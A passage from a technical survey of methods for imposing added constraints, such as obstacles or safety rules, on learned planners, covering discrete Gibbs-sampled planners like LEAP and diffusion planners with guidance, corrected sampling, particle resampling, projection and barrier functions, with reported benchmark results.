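The medium test combined the maze planner, trained in a 10 by 10 maze, with the single-room pick-up planner. Together they picked up an object in the maze in 43.0% of trials, compared with 15.5% for Decision Transformer and 11.5% for Implicit Q-Learning. Separately, LEAP reached the goal in 62.5% of trials in a maze of that size and completed 67.0% of pick-up tasks in a single room. If a combined trial required both skills and they failed independently, about 42% of trials would succeed, close to the 43.0% observed. The failures are probably not fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck, but there is no sign that adding the energies did much harm.

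Chen and colleagues conclude that the two competing methods can't be applied directly to combined tasks. A single planner trained on the whole task would be a more demanding comparison, and would show how much performance the designer loses by combining existing planners instead of retraining.

### Comparing the search methods

In tests without any added constraint, Chen and colleagues also compared Gibbs sampling with two other ways to search for a plan with low learned energy. Random shooting takes the best of 30 random plans. The cross-entropy method keeps the best three of 30 plans in each round and changes one action at a time to make the next 30.

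| Energy | Random shooting | Cross-entropy method | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked model | 23.3% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

For the masked model, Gibbs sampling was only five points better than the cross-entropy method, but it probably needed much less computation. Gibbs sampling's 62.5% matches LEAP's result in the 10 by 10 maze, where plans have ten actions and the sampler runs for 30 iterations. If the comparison used that maze, a Gibbs run needed about 30 network passes, while the cross-entropy method needed 300 passes in every round to score 30 plans.

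The classifier did worse with both of the more thorough searches than with random shooting. This would be expected if it wrongly gives some bad plans a very low energy, since a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

### New mazes are not new constraints

Karthikeyan and Pant later tested LEAP in two studies of planners that have to adapt to unfamiliar worlds. They describe this as adapting to "unseen constraints", meaning things such as walls and locked doors. A planner can be good at this and still be bad at following an added rule. The network receives an image of the new maze, including its walls, so these studies test whether its predictions are still good in an unfamiliar layout. A constraint energy gives the search information that the network lacks, and testing it means checking whether the final plan obeys the added rule.

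Besides the lava test, Chen and colleagues trained LEAP in an empty 8 by 8 room and tested it with 14 obstacles, where it reached the goal in 77.5% of trials. They also trained it in single rooms and tested it in mazes. In a four-room maze it succeeded in 64.0% of trials, more than either baseline. In a nine-room maze, Implicit Q-Learning did slightly better, succeeding in 65.5% of trials compared with LEAP's 61.0%.

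#### Adaptformer

Adaptformer, the first of the two later planners, is similar to LEAP but proposes its own goals and intermediate goals. Its training penalises overconfidence, as GenPlan's does. Karthikeyan and Pant trained it to reach one goal and tested it with two. In a 10 by 10 maze, it succeeded in 53% of runs, while LEAP succeeded in 37% even though it was given the true goal positions. With closed doors in the maze, the rates were 48% and 23%. The reported spreads in these mazes were large, at 16 to 29 points. On two tasks with longer instructions, the planners were about equal, with LEAP slightly ahead on one (21% against 18%).

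The gap between the two planners was largest when the training data was very poor. Both learned from a single random walk of 100 steps in which the agent never opened, picked up or dropped anything, and then had to get through rooms connected by doors. Adaptformer succeeded in 71% of runs. LEAP failed all 150 of its runs because it got stuck in a loop each time.

This is consistent with LEAP's tolerance of noisy demonstrations, where a quarter of the actions are random but the rest still lead to the goal. A random walk favors no action over any other, so a plan that resembles the data isn't especially likely to reach a goal.

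The result does matter for added constraints. If opening a door is the only permitted way out, a planner that gives "open" almost no probability will rarely find it, whatever the constraint energy. Karthikeyan and Pant attribute Adaptformer's success to its varied intermediate goals and its more random choices, which leave it able to take actions that no demonstrator used. For a safety rule, this is also a drawback, because the demonstrations don't show what those actions lead to.

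#### GenPlan

In the GenPlan study, LEAP and Decision Transformer received their goals from the simulator, but GenPlan had to generate its own. Karthikeyan and Pant trained all three to reach one goal in a simple room and then tested them on five harder tasks, each in 250 new layouts.

| Task | GenPlan | LEAP | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with two goals | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.6% |
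| Maze with one goal | 62.0% | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Maze with closed doors | 34.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Maze with two goals | 34.8% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Objects in order, with blocked paths | 42.0% | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| Average | 52.3% | 38.4% | 18.2% |

LEAP did worst in the maze with closed doors, a task that requires an action missing from its training. It often stalled, and Karthikeyan and Pant suggest that its sampler may choose actions that don't fit the goals, even when the goals are correct.

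The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LEAP. In four of the five tasks it had ten iterations to produce a ten-action plan, whereas Chen and colleagues used 30 for plans of that length. More iterations had helped LEAP in their tests, so its average of 38.4% could be too low. But LEAP had the advantage of receiving the goal locations, and it was already slow. Testing it in 250 mazes of 10 by 10 cells took ten minutes, compared with three for GenPlan and two for Decision Transformer.

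When training and testing used the same kind of task, the older planners ranked differently in the two studies. In a 19 by 19 maze, LEAP beat Decision Transformer by 42.5% to 22.0% in Chen and colleagues' tests, but Decision Transformer won by 40.0% to 33.2% in Karthikeyan and Pant's version. LEAP had 50 iterations in both studies, though for 20 actions instead of 15 in the newer one, so too few iterations can't easily explain the change. The newer maze also had more obstacles, and the teams trained their models separately. Small differences between planners in BabyAI may therefore not carry over between studies.

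Neither study added a constraint energy, so the results give little evidence about whether Adaptformer or GenPlan would avoid lava that is missing from their networks' inputs.

### Explicit rules in newer discrete planners

More recent work imposes explicit rules on planners that choose among discrete actions. Several of these planners use masked diffusion, which starts from a fully masked plan and reveals the actions over multiple steps. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this process as well suited to constraints, but adds that diffusion alone does not guarantee a correct result.

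*Collaborative Planning for UAV-UGV Teams under Operational Constraints* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a planner, called MEND, for drones and ground vehicles. The drones must visit 15 or 45 places and recharge on the vehicles when their batteries run low. Each time MEND reveals an action, logical rules set the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescale the rest. This is the same as a constraint energy with infinite weight on single actions.

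MEND completed every task across eight combinations of team and mission size. The same kind of model without the rules completed 62.6% to 92.3% of tasks when it revealed actions in random order, and 77.2% to 98.2% when it revealed the highest-confidence actions first. Deng and colleagues attribute the unfinished tasks to rule violations, but like Chen and colleagues, they report task completion instead of counting violations.

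The rules can also determine what a drone does next. If it doesn't have enough energy for any task and a vehicle is within reach, the rules only allow it to recharge. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from the knowledge that the designers wrote into rules like this one.

The rules were also not new to the planner, because its demonstrations came from an exact optimiser that already obeyed them. Deng and colleagues prove that removing forbidden actions brings the planner's distribution closer to the true one, or at least no further from it. Their proof assumes that true plans never break the rules, so removing forbidden actions shifts probability from actions that no demonstrator would take to actions that one might take. If a rule is added after training, the demonstrators may have routinely broken it, so the proof no longer applies.

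In *Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching*, Redondo Garcia, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora (2026) tested what rules about single steps can achieve. Their planner learned from 109 demonstrations of a person remotely controlling a robot to build a tower of three cubes. It generates a list of instructions, such as "pick the green cube", and the movements to carry them out. A grammar determines what can come next. For example, the name of a cube must follow "pick". Once an end marker appears, the planner leaves the rest of the plan blank.

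These two measures raised the share of valid plans from 55% to 68%. The remaining plans are mostly or entirely grammatical but can still be impossible, for example because they call for picking up a cube with another on top. For tasks that needed at least 13 more actions, the valid share rose only from 5% to 10%. If errors were independent, a 10% success rate over 13 actions would mean each action was right about 84% of the time. Redondo Garcia and colleagues had a symbolic model that could detect impossible plans, but they used it only for evaluation. Changes to the training raised the valid share to 76% overall and 33% for long tasks, which suggests that the quality of the base planner matters at least as much as the grammar.

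*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints* takes the opposite approach to a test-time rule.

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) adds a rule to the training loss of a Decision Transformer, so each new rule requires retraining. The rules are written in LTLf, a logic for finite sequences, and an example is "reach the goal and never touch a bomb". Without the extra loss, the agent always hit a bomb. With a weight of 0.6 on the rule, it never hit a bomb but never reached the goal either. It avoided bombs and reached the goal only with a weight of 0.8.

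The result at 0.6 illustrates why a low violation rate is not enough, and the lava test illustrates the same about counting only arrivals. *P3* (2026), which adds constraints to continuous diffusion planners at test time, covers both with "clean success", the share of trials in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any added constraint. None of these tests on discrete planners combines clean success, a rule that the demonstrations break, and an energy that scores whole plans inside the search.

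## Adding constraint energies to diffusion planners

LEAP's Gibbs sampler picks from a handful of actions at each position in the plan. A joint angle or a car's location can take any value in a range, so a sampler can't check every candidate. Many planners for continuous motion instead use diffusion, which changes the whole plan at every denoising step.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, an early planner of this kind. Its plan is a table with one column per time step, and each column holds a state and an action. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to recorded trajectories, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to make them unrecognisable. To make a plan, Diffuser fills the table with noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh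 noise. After each update, it resets the first state to the agent's actual state. The agent carries out the first action and plans again.

At each step the network uses only nearby moments to adjust each part of the plan, but over many steps the adjustments spread through the whole plan. This lets Diffuser join pieces of its training routes in new ways. For example, after training only on straight routes, it could produce V-shaped ones.

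### The denoising direction as an energy gradient

Let $\tau$ be a clean plan and $y = \tau + \sigma\epsilon$ the same plan after adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy plans have their own distribution, $p_\sigma(y)$, which is a blurred version of the base planner's distribution $p(\tau)$. Dai and Du use a result called Tweedie's formula to connect it to denoising:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

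$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid y]$ is the average of all the clean plans that could have produced $y$, weighted by how likely each one is given $y$. A network that predicts the noise accurately also gives this average, since subtracting the expected noise from $y$ leaves the expected clean plan. The vector from $y$ to this average points in the direction in which $\log p_\sigma$ rises fastest, and dividing it by $\sigma^2$ gives the gradient. Denoising therefore moves the plan downhill on the learned energy at that noise level, $E_\sigma(y) = -\log p_\sigma(y)$.

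For a one-dimensional example, suppose a planner only has to choose how far right of centre a robot passes through a wide doorway. The demonstrators' positions, in metres, follow a bell curve with centre 0 and variance 1. If the noise also has variance 1 and the noisy position is 2, the best estimate of the clean position is 1, so the gradient is −1.

A diffusion planner therefore has a separate learned energy for each noise level. The energies at high noise levels are smoother, which makes it easier for a plan to move between routes early in sampling. The network usually outputs only the gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the energy but not the energy itself, so the planner can't compare the energies of two finished plans.

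### Guidance

Janner and colleagues write the distribution they want as $p(\tau)h(\tau)$, where $h$ can describe a reward, a goal or a constraint. With $h(\tau) = \exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))$, this is the combined distribution from the earlier sections. At each denoising step, Diffuser draws a slightly cleaner plan from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Guidance shifts the mean down the slope of the constraint energy:

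$$\mu_{\text{guided}} = \mu - \lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla E_c(\mu)$$

The constraint energy must be differentiable and have a nonzero gradient wherever the plan needs correction, so a yes-or-no lava penalty won't work. The covariance makes the correction large when the noise is high and small near the end of denoising.

Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model*, use guidance to transfer a planner between robot arms. They trained it on the Franka Panda and ran it on three other arms without retraining. The guidance term computes where each part of the new arm would be for a given set of joint angles, so it can steer that arm away from obstacles. The term is modeled on control barrier functions, but it only adjusts the plan during denoising and does not guarantee that the arm will avoid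 collisions.

A person can also supply the added preference. *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (2025) describes an earlier method, Inference-Time Policy Steering, in which a user steers a robot by sketching a path, choosing a point or physically correcting it.

### Why adding the gradients gives the wrong distribution

Janner and colleagues state that sampling exactly from $p(\tau)h(\tau)$ is intractable, and that their formula is an approximation that needs $h$ to be smooth. To see what the approximation leaves out, let $q(\tau)$ be the combined distribution. A correct sampler would denoise through blurred versions of $q$, just as the base planner denoises through blurred versions of $p$. Blurring $q$ gives

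$$q_\sigma(y) \propto \int p(\tau)\,e^{-\lambda E_c(\tau)}\,\mathcal{N}(y;\tau,\sigma^2)\,d\tau = p_\sigma(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda E_c(\tau)} \mid y\right]$$

where $\mathcal{N}(y;\tau,\sigma^2)$ is the bell curve of the noise. The gradient to add to the base planner's is therefore

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda E_c(\tau)} \mid y\right]$$

This term averages the constraint factor over every clean plan that the noisy plan could turn into. Guidance instead uses $-\lambda\nabla E_c(y)$, which treats the noisy plan as the finished one. The two agree when no noise is left but can differ a lot before then.

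In the doorway example, suppose a new rule favours passing 2 metres to the right, with $\lambda E_c(x) = (x-2)^2/2$. Multiplying the base planner's bell curve by the constraint's gives a combined distribution with centre 1 and variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 leaves the centre at 1 and raises the variance to 1.5. If the noise is added first, the base planner's distribution has centre 0 and variance 2, and multiplying it by the unchanged constraint factor gives a centre of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67. At position 0, the correct extra push to the right is 0.67, but guidance applies a push of 2.

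The excess push still affects the finished plans. In this example, the final distributions have exact formulas if the sampler takes many small steps from a very high noise level. The table also covers a second term that comes from another diffusion planner, with centre 2 and variance 1, when the sampler adds the two planners' gradients at each noise level.

| Method | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|
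| Combined distribution (correct) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Guidance with the plain constraint energy | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| Sum of two diffusion planners' gradients | 1 | 0.33 |

Guidance overshoots towards the rule and loses almost half the variance. That seems fairly harmless here, and a designer worried about safety might even welcome it. In general, though, $\lambda$ no longer has the meaning it had in the formulas for violation rates, so a designer can't use those formulas to choose a weight.

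*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) identified this error for products of diffusion models and showed that it also affects guidance. The exception is guidance from a classifier trained on noisy examples to predict whether the clean version meets a condition. Such a classifier learns the average in the correct formula, so guidance with a weight of 1 is exact if both networks are perfect. Any other weight reintroduces the error. The exception doesn't cover a rule written after training, because no such classifier exists for it.

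Evaluating the constraint on the denoised estimate instead of the noisy plan is an improvement that takes little extra computation. In the doorway example, it reduces the push at position 0 from 2 to 1. This is still more than 0.67 because a single estimate does not account for the spread of possible clean plans.

### Correcting the plan at each noise level

The remedy in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* keeps the summed gradients but changes how the sampler uses them. At each noise level, the sum $E_\sigma(y) + \lambda E_c(y)$ is a valid energy. Although the distributions it defines are not blurred versions of $q$, they lead gradually from a broad distribution to $q$, because at zero noise the sum is the combined energy. The sampler therefore takes several steps at each level, letting the plan settle into that level's distribution before lowering the noise.

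The simplest way to settle is Langevin dynamics, which takes a small step downhill and adds noise:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla\left[E_\sigma(y) + \lambda E_c(y)\right] + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise of variance 1. Existing diffusion code can implement this by running the denoising update several times at the same noise level, with the added noise multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. In the doorway example, enough of these steps at noise level zero bring the centre back to 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the variance settles at 0.56 rather than 0.5 because the steps have finite size.

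Accepting or rejecting each step by the Metropolis–Hastings rule removes the remaining bias. This requires the energy itself, which an ordinary diffusion network doesn't provide. Du and Durkan's team therefore also trained networks that define a single energy value, then differentiated it to get the gradient. This doubles the memory and computation, and the sampling can take five times as long as ordinary denoising.

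Their clearest test used two distributions in the plane, a ring of eight blobs and a narrow vertical strip, whose product lies where the strip crosses the ring. The score was the samples' average log-likelihood under the true product, so higher is better. Ordinary denoising with summed gradients scored −6.47. Adding noise levels until it used as much computation as the corrected samplers raised its score only to −2.92. Among the corrected samplers, Langevin steps scored 1.79, and the best methods with an accept-or-reject step scored about 2.7.

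Their image tests show bigger practical gains, but the cause is less clear. In one test, the network had to draw up to five cubes at requested positions by adding up one condition per cube. With an energy network, the best sampler raised the success rate for five cubes from 51.0% to 72.7%. But it also raised the rate for a single cube from 71.0% to 91.6%, where there was only one condition and so nothing to add up. In another test, a classifier guided the network towards images of a requested type, and the share of images the classifier recognised rose from 18.6% to 94.6%. Their formula for that test has a weight of 1 and a classifier trained on noisy images, so guidance should already be exact. Some of the gain must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from repairing mistakes the networks make during denoising.

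None of these tests involved plans, but the problem they found with clipping probably applies to planners too. Many diffusion programs clip intermediate values to a fixed range, and with clipping the corrected samplers drifted towards images of uniform texture. A planner that clips its actions at every noise level could fail in a similar way. The method also failed when the two distributions did not overlap, as any method must if no plan satisfies both.

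### Weighted particles

Another repair runs several plans, called particles, at once. After each denoising step, the planner estimates the clean plan that each particle is heading for and computes its constraint energy. If $\hat\tau_i$ is the estimate at noise level $i$, the particle's weight for the step down to level $i-1$ is

$$w = \exp\left(-\lambda\left[E_c(\hat\tau_{i-1}) - E_c(\hat\tau_i)\right]\right)$$

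The planner then resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, copying those that are improving and dropping those that are getting worse. If the first weight is $\exp(-\lambda E_c)$ for the first estimate, every energy term except the last cancels in the product, so a particle's total weight over the run is $\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))$. With an accurate base planner and enough particles, the result approaches the combined distribution.

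This method doesn't need the constraint's gradient, so it can handle a yes-or-no rule. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) describes such particle methods as working with arbitrary rewards, and notes that they only steer within the distribution of actions the policy already has. Copying a particle doesn't create a new route, so resampling doesn't help if no particle is heading around the lava.

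Even when there is a good particle, variety can disappear quickly. Suppose four particles have constraint energies of 0, 1, 1 and 3, and $\lambda = 2$. The first then gets 79% of the weight, and the effective sample size, by the usual measure, is about 1.6.

Using particles also slows planning. *VG-Steer* (2026) measured the slowdown for a robot policy that needs about 61 milliseconds to generate a chunk of actions. The full version of VLS, Liu and colleagues' steering method, took about 20 times as long as the unsteered policy because its resampling runs the policy again for each particle. With gradients alone, it took only 1.1 times as long. But fast guidance doesn't necessarily help. Plain gradient guidance with a fixed step size succeeded in 23.8% of trials, slightly less than the same policy without steering. *VG-Steer* also found that its own method helped competent base policies more,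 as one would expect if steering selects among existing skills and doesn't add new ones.

### Alternating between the planner and the constraint

Split Gibbs sampling avoids adding the two gradients at all. It uses two copies of the plan, $x$ for the base planner and $z$ for the constraint, and ties them together with a penalty on the distance between them:

$$\pi(x,z) \propto p(x)\,\exp(-\lambda E_c(z))\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

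Each round has two steps:

1. Hold $x$ fixed and draw $z$ from the constraint factor times the distance penalty. This step doesn't use the network.
2. Hold $z$ fixed and draw $x$ from $p(x)$ times the distance penalty.

The second step is ordinary denoising. The distance penalty has the same form as the noise in a diffusion model, so the planner can treat $z$ as a plan with noise of standard deviation $\rho$ and denoise it from that level to zero. This avoids the noised-product error because denoising and applying the constraint are separate steps.

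The price is that the constraint now acts on $x$ only through $z$, which blurs it. A small $\rho$ reduces the blur but ties the copies so tightly that neither can move far in one round. The doorway example again has exact formulas:

| $\rho^2$ | Centre of $x$ | Variance of $x$ | Rounds to halve the distance to the final centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 3.6 |
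| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.502 | 35 |

The correct values are 1 and 0.5, so the method is already close at $\rho^2 = 0.1$. A planner can start with a large $\rho$ to find the right area and then shrink it. The copy $x$ stays too close to the demonstrators, and $z$ stays too close to the rule. Under a hard constraint, every $z$ satisfies the rule, but $x$ may still break it slightly.

#### Plans made of discrete actions

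Gradients exist only for continuous plans. Dai and Du explain that diffusion models for discrete data instead learn ratios of probabilities between neighbouring sequences, or the probabilities of hidden symbols. The noised-product error has a counterpart in discrete plans. When a masked diffusion planner reveals an action, the correct factor averages $e^{-\lambda E_c}$ over all the ways to complete the plan. A planner like MEND, which rules out forbidden actions as it reveals them, accounts only for the actions revealed so far.

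Split Gibbs sampling also works for discrete actions if the penalty counts the positions where $x$ and $z$ differ. In the two-step lava example with a hard constraint, if each differing action multiplies the probability by 1/4, the planner's step flips each action with probability 1/5. The constraint step then draws $z$ as either LL or RR, with the one nearer to $x$ more likely. Starting from $z$ = LL, the sampler reaches RR after 4.25 rounds on average, whereas Gibbs sampling one action at a time never reaches it. Split sampling succeeds because $x$ can pass through the lava and $z$ redraws both actions together. In a long plan, drawing a whole permitted $z$ can itself be a hard search problem.

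### A limit on exact conditional sampling

Corrected samplers converge in theory, but they aren't guaranteed to do so in a reasonable time. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proved that no method can be fast in every case. In its setting, a diffusion model gives the prior $p(x)$, a measurement $m$ gives partial information about $x$, and the task is to sample from $p(x \mid m) \propto p(x)\,p(m \mid x)$. This is the combined distribution with $-\log p(m \mid x)$ as the constraint energy.

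The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the most basic assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, there are cases where sampling from the diffusion model alone is provably fast, but every algorithm for the conditional task takes superpolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a model might generate pairs of an input and its output under a one-way function. Drawing a random pair is easy because one can pick an input and compute its output, but finding an input that matches a given output requires inverting the function.

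Gupta and colleagues also show that if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, even though it can take exponential time. Under that assumption, no general-purpose repair can be both accurate and fast for every base planner and every constraint. This limits diffusion planners in the same way that the satisfiability argument limits Gibbs sampling. Everyday planning problems may still be tractable, since choosing between two lanes is very different from inverting a one-way function.

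### Adding up obstacles

Adding energies can help a diffusion planner handle unfamiliar surroundings with more obstacles than it was trained on. Dai and Du describe a planner trained on mazes with six obstacles. In a maze with more, it conditions the same model on different groups of obstacles, adds the resulting energies and finds a collision-free route without retraining.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition*, did this for a small-scale racing car among static and moving obstacles. They start from the noise prediction of a model that sees no obstacles, then add a weighted difference for each obstacle:

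$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + \sum_i \nu_i\left(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_0\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the prediction given obstacle $i$, and $\nu_i$ is its weight. Subtracting $\epsilon_0$ from each $\epsilon_i$ stops the planner from counting ordinary driving habits once per obstacle.

They also worry about another problem with adding network outputs. A network that outputs arrows directly may produce a field that isn't the gradient of any energy, so following the arrows can lead round in a circle. To avoid this, they use the network's output $f$ to define the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2$, then differentiate that energy to get the arrows. This ensures a consistent energy at every noise level, but doesn't by itself make the summed gradient correct for the noised product.

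Mao and colleagues combine the summed energies with a filter. The planner generates a batch of trajectories, and the filter discards any that collide or turn faster than the car can. It picks the best of the rest by length, smoothness and clearance. If none passes, the planner tries again, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the car stops. In simulation, planning took 0.21 seconds on average and failed 0.57% of the time. On the real car, the average clearance from obstacles was 0.26 metres. The failure rate reflects both the summed energies and the filter, so it doesn't measure how often the energies alone produce a safe plan.

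### Late guidance in a driving planner

G2DP, the driving planner by Yu and colleagues, guides only the last part of denoising. One network generates the car's path as a series of positions and headings, and a second produces the occupancy maps used to compute the constraint energy. The team trained the two networks separately and connected them only at test time. The planner interpolates between neighbouring map cells, so the energy changes smoothly as the planned path moves and has a gradient almost everywhere.

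The planner takes ten denoising steps and applies guidance only in steps 8 and 9. Yu and colleagues explain that the early steps settle the overall shape of the manoeuvre, and that applying gradients during those steps can disrupt what the car was going to do. In their tests on difficult scenarios in which the other cars react, the best setting scored 77.6, and extending guidance back to step 6 did not improve the score and could lower it.

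The noised-product error suggests a further reason. Early in denoising, the noisy path may cross cells that the finished path would never enter, so its cost is a poor guide to the risk. Near the end, the plain gradient is close to the correct one, but guidance has less time to act. In the doorway example, guidance that starts when the noise variance has fallen to 0.1 moves the centre only to 0.18, while the correct value is 1. Late guidance therefore suits small corrections to a nearly correct path better than switching to another route. A car that replans many times a second may be able to add up small corrections, and in one of the team's examples G2DP changed lanes in time to pass a stopped vehicle.

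The fairest test of the guidance compares the same planner with and without it, on difficult scenarios where the other cars replay recorded movements. Scores are out of 100.

| Guidance | Overall | Collision avoidance | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Distance to individual road users | 74.7 | 89.9 | 83.3 |
| Cost grid | 80.1 | 92.8 | 91.9 |

The distance-based version did worse overall than no guidance, even though it received the other road users' true future movements. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of comfort to abrupt late manoeuvres. A smooth cost based on imperfect predictions did better than this sharp one, so the form of the constraint energy matters as well as when the planner applies it.

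Comparisons with other planners are harder to interpret. On the reactive version of the difficult scenarios, G2DP scored 77.6 and the earlier Diffusion Planner scored 69.2. Nearly half of that lead came from removing other cars' recent movements from G2DP's input, since G2DP scored 73.9 when they were included. On 335 hand-made scenarios from another test set, the version with those inputs scored 92.8 for collision avoidance, compared with Diffusion Planner's 84.8, but its overall score of 61.7 was about the same as the 61.8 scored by Flow Planner, a competing system.

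In a third set, recorded by drones over busy streets, G2DP scored 81.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 70.3 for Diffusion Planner and 80.0 for a rule-based planner. It scored only 68.5 for staying in the drivable area, so the cost grid apparently wasn't enough to keep the car on unfamiliar roads.

Yu and colleagues also tried a rule-based module that refines the finished path. On the difficult reactive scenarios, it raised G2DP's score from 77.6 to 81.7 and Diffusion Planner's from 69.2 to 82.0, so G2DP no longer scored higher.

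## Enforcing constraints exactly in the plan

Guidance can't guarantee that a given plan is permitted, because a finite weight always leaves forbidden plans some probability. The network can also undo a correction, because its next denoising step may move the path back towards the obstacle. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested guidance in a maze with obstacles added after training. Guidance cut the average time that a rolling ball spent inside the obstacles from 46 steps to 26, but only 4% of runs avoided them altogether.

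Exact methods require the plan to satisfy the constraint instead of penalizing violations. A diffusion planner outputs a list of positions, so the requirement can apply to those positions alone, to the path between them as well, or to the motion that results when a controller executes the plan. Some methods also impose it on the noisy intermediate plans produced during denoising.

### Projection onto the permitted set

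Projection replaces a plan with the nearest permitted one:

$$\Pi(\tau) = \arg\min_{\tau' \in S} \lVert \tau' - \tau \rVert^2$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted plans. If the plan is a list of velocities and the rule is a speed limit, projection simply shortens every velocity that is too large.

Projection is harder with obstacles. Suppose a path runs through a round pillar, with one waypoint just left of the pillar's centre and the next just right of it. Projection moves the first to the pillar's left edge and the second to its right edge. Both waypoints are now permitted, but the path between them still goes through the pillar. The designer can limit how far the robot moves between waypoints, but then the projection has to adjust the whole plan at once. A general-purpose solver may return a plan that is only locally the nearest to the original, or fail to find a permitted plan.

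Projection also produces a different mixture of plans than a hard constraint does. Suppose a new rule in the doorway example requires passing at least 1 metre to the right of centre. A hard constraint keeps only the 16% of plans that already comply, and these pass 1.53 metres to the right on average. Projecting the finished plans instead moves the other 84% to exactly 1 metre, which brings the average to 1.08 metres.

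An earlier method, projected diffusion, projects the plan after every denoising step, so the network can adjust the rest of the plan to fit the correction. If the solver succeeds at the last step, the positions in the finished plan are permitted. Giaretta and colleagues object that the constraints need to hold only in the finished plan, and that forcing noisy plans to obey them distorts the denoising. Early on, a noisy path may wander all over the maze, so the noise mostly determines which side of an obstacle projection moves a waypoint to.

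### Barrier functions during denoising

A control barrier function $h(s)$ is zero or positive when the state $s$ is safe and negative when it isn't. A common condition limits how fast it may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\kappa h$$

Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall and $\kappa$ is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. The distance can shrink no faster than exponentially, so the robot never reaches the wall. A safety filter usually applies the condition by finding the permitted action closest to the planner's original action.

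SafeDiffuser, an earlier planner, applies this condition over denoising steps instead of seconds. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the denoising direction that meets the condition. SafeFlow uses the same idea with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Once the noisy plan is permitted, it stays permitted for the remaining steps. The positions in the finished plan are therefore safe if the plan became permitted by the last step and every optimisation problem had a solution.

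*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) points out that limiting how a waypoint moves from one denoising step to the next doesn't limit how fast the robot approaches a wall, because a denoising step is not a moment in the robot's motion. Nor does it ensure that the robot can physically follow the waypoints. The optimisation also takes time. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) considers it impractical for planners that denoise many candidates in parallel, since they would have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every candidate at every step.

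### Barrier functions over the motion

PC-Diffuser, Ku and Lyu's planner for self-driving cars, applies the barrier condition to a simulation of the drive. At each denoising step, the network estimates the finished path. A tracking controller then follows this path in a simple car model, producing a steering angle and a speed for each moment. A filter corrects the speeds, and the corrected drive goes back into the denoising process.

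The barrier function $h$ is the distance between two cars minus a safety margin. Each car is a line segment along its length with half its width added on each side, which wastes less space than a circle around the car. The filter keeps the planned steering and changes only the speed, so the car stays on a path typical of the network's output. Fixing the steering also makes the condition easy to satisfy, because $dh/dt = cv$, where $v$ is the speed and $c$ depends on the positions and directions of the cars. If $c$ is zero or positive, any speed is allowed. If $c$ is negative, stopping makes the rate zero, which meets the condition whenever the car is currently safe.

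This proof covers the simulated motion, but it makes strong assumptions. The rate $cv$ includes only the car's own movement, so a stopped car satisfies the condition even if another car is about to hit it. The proof also assumes the filter can choose any speed, including an immediate stop, while real brakes need time. Finally, it assumes that only one pair of points on the two cars is closest, but there may be several when the cars are exactly parallel.

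Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser on driving scenarios in which the original diffusion planner always collided, and PC-Diffuser collided in 10.29% of them. Because the scenarios were all ones the original planner had failed, changing the planner could not have raised the collision rate. The overall driving score also improved on two standard test sets, which is better evidence that the filter doesn't make ordinary driving worse. The remaining collisions show that the theorem's assumptions don't always hold, even in a simulator.

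### Controlling only the finished plan

DiRecT, the method of Giaretta and colleagues, leaves the noisy plan free to break the rule and constrains only the clean plan that it is heading for. At each noise level, the planner

1. takes an ordinary denoising step;
2. estimates the clean plan $\hat\tau$ from the result;
3. finds the nearest permitted plan $\tau^*$ to that estimate;
4. shifts the noisy plan by $\alpha(\tau^* - \hat\tau)$, where $\alpha$ is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the clean plan at that level.

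After the last step, the planner returns $\tau^*$. It can also add a preference, such as keeping two robots' paths apart, to the objective in step 3.

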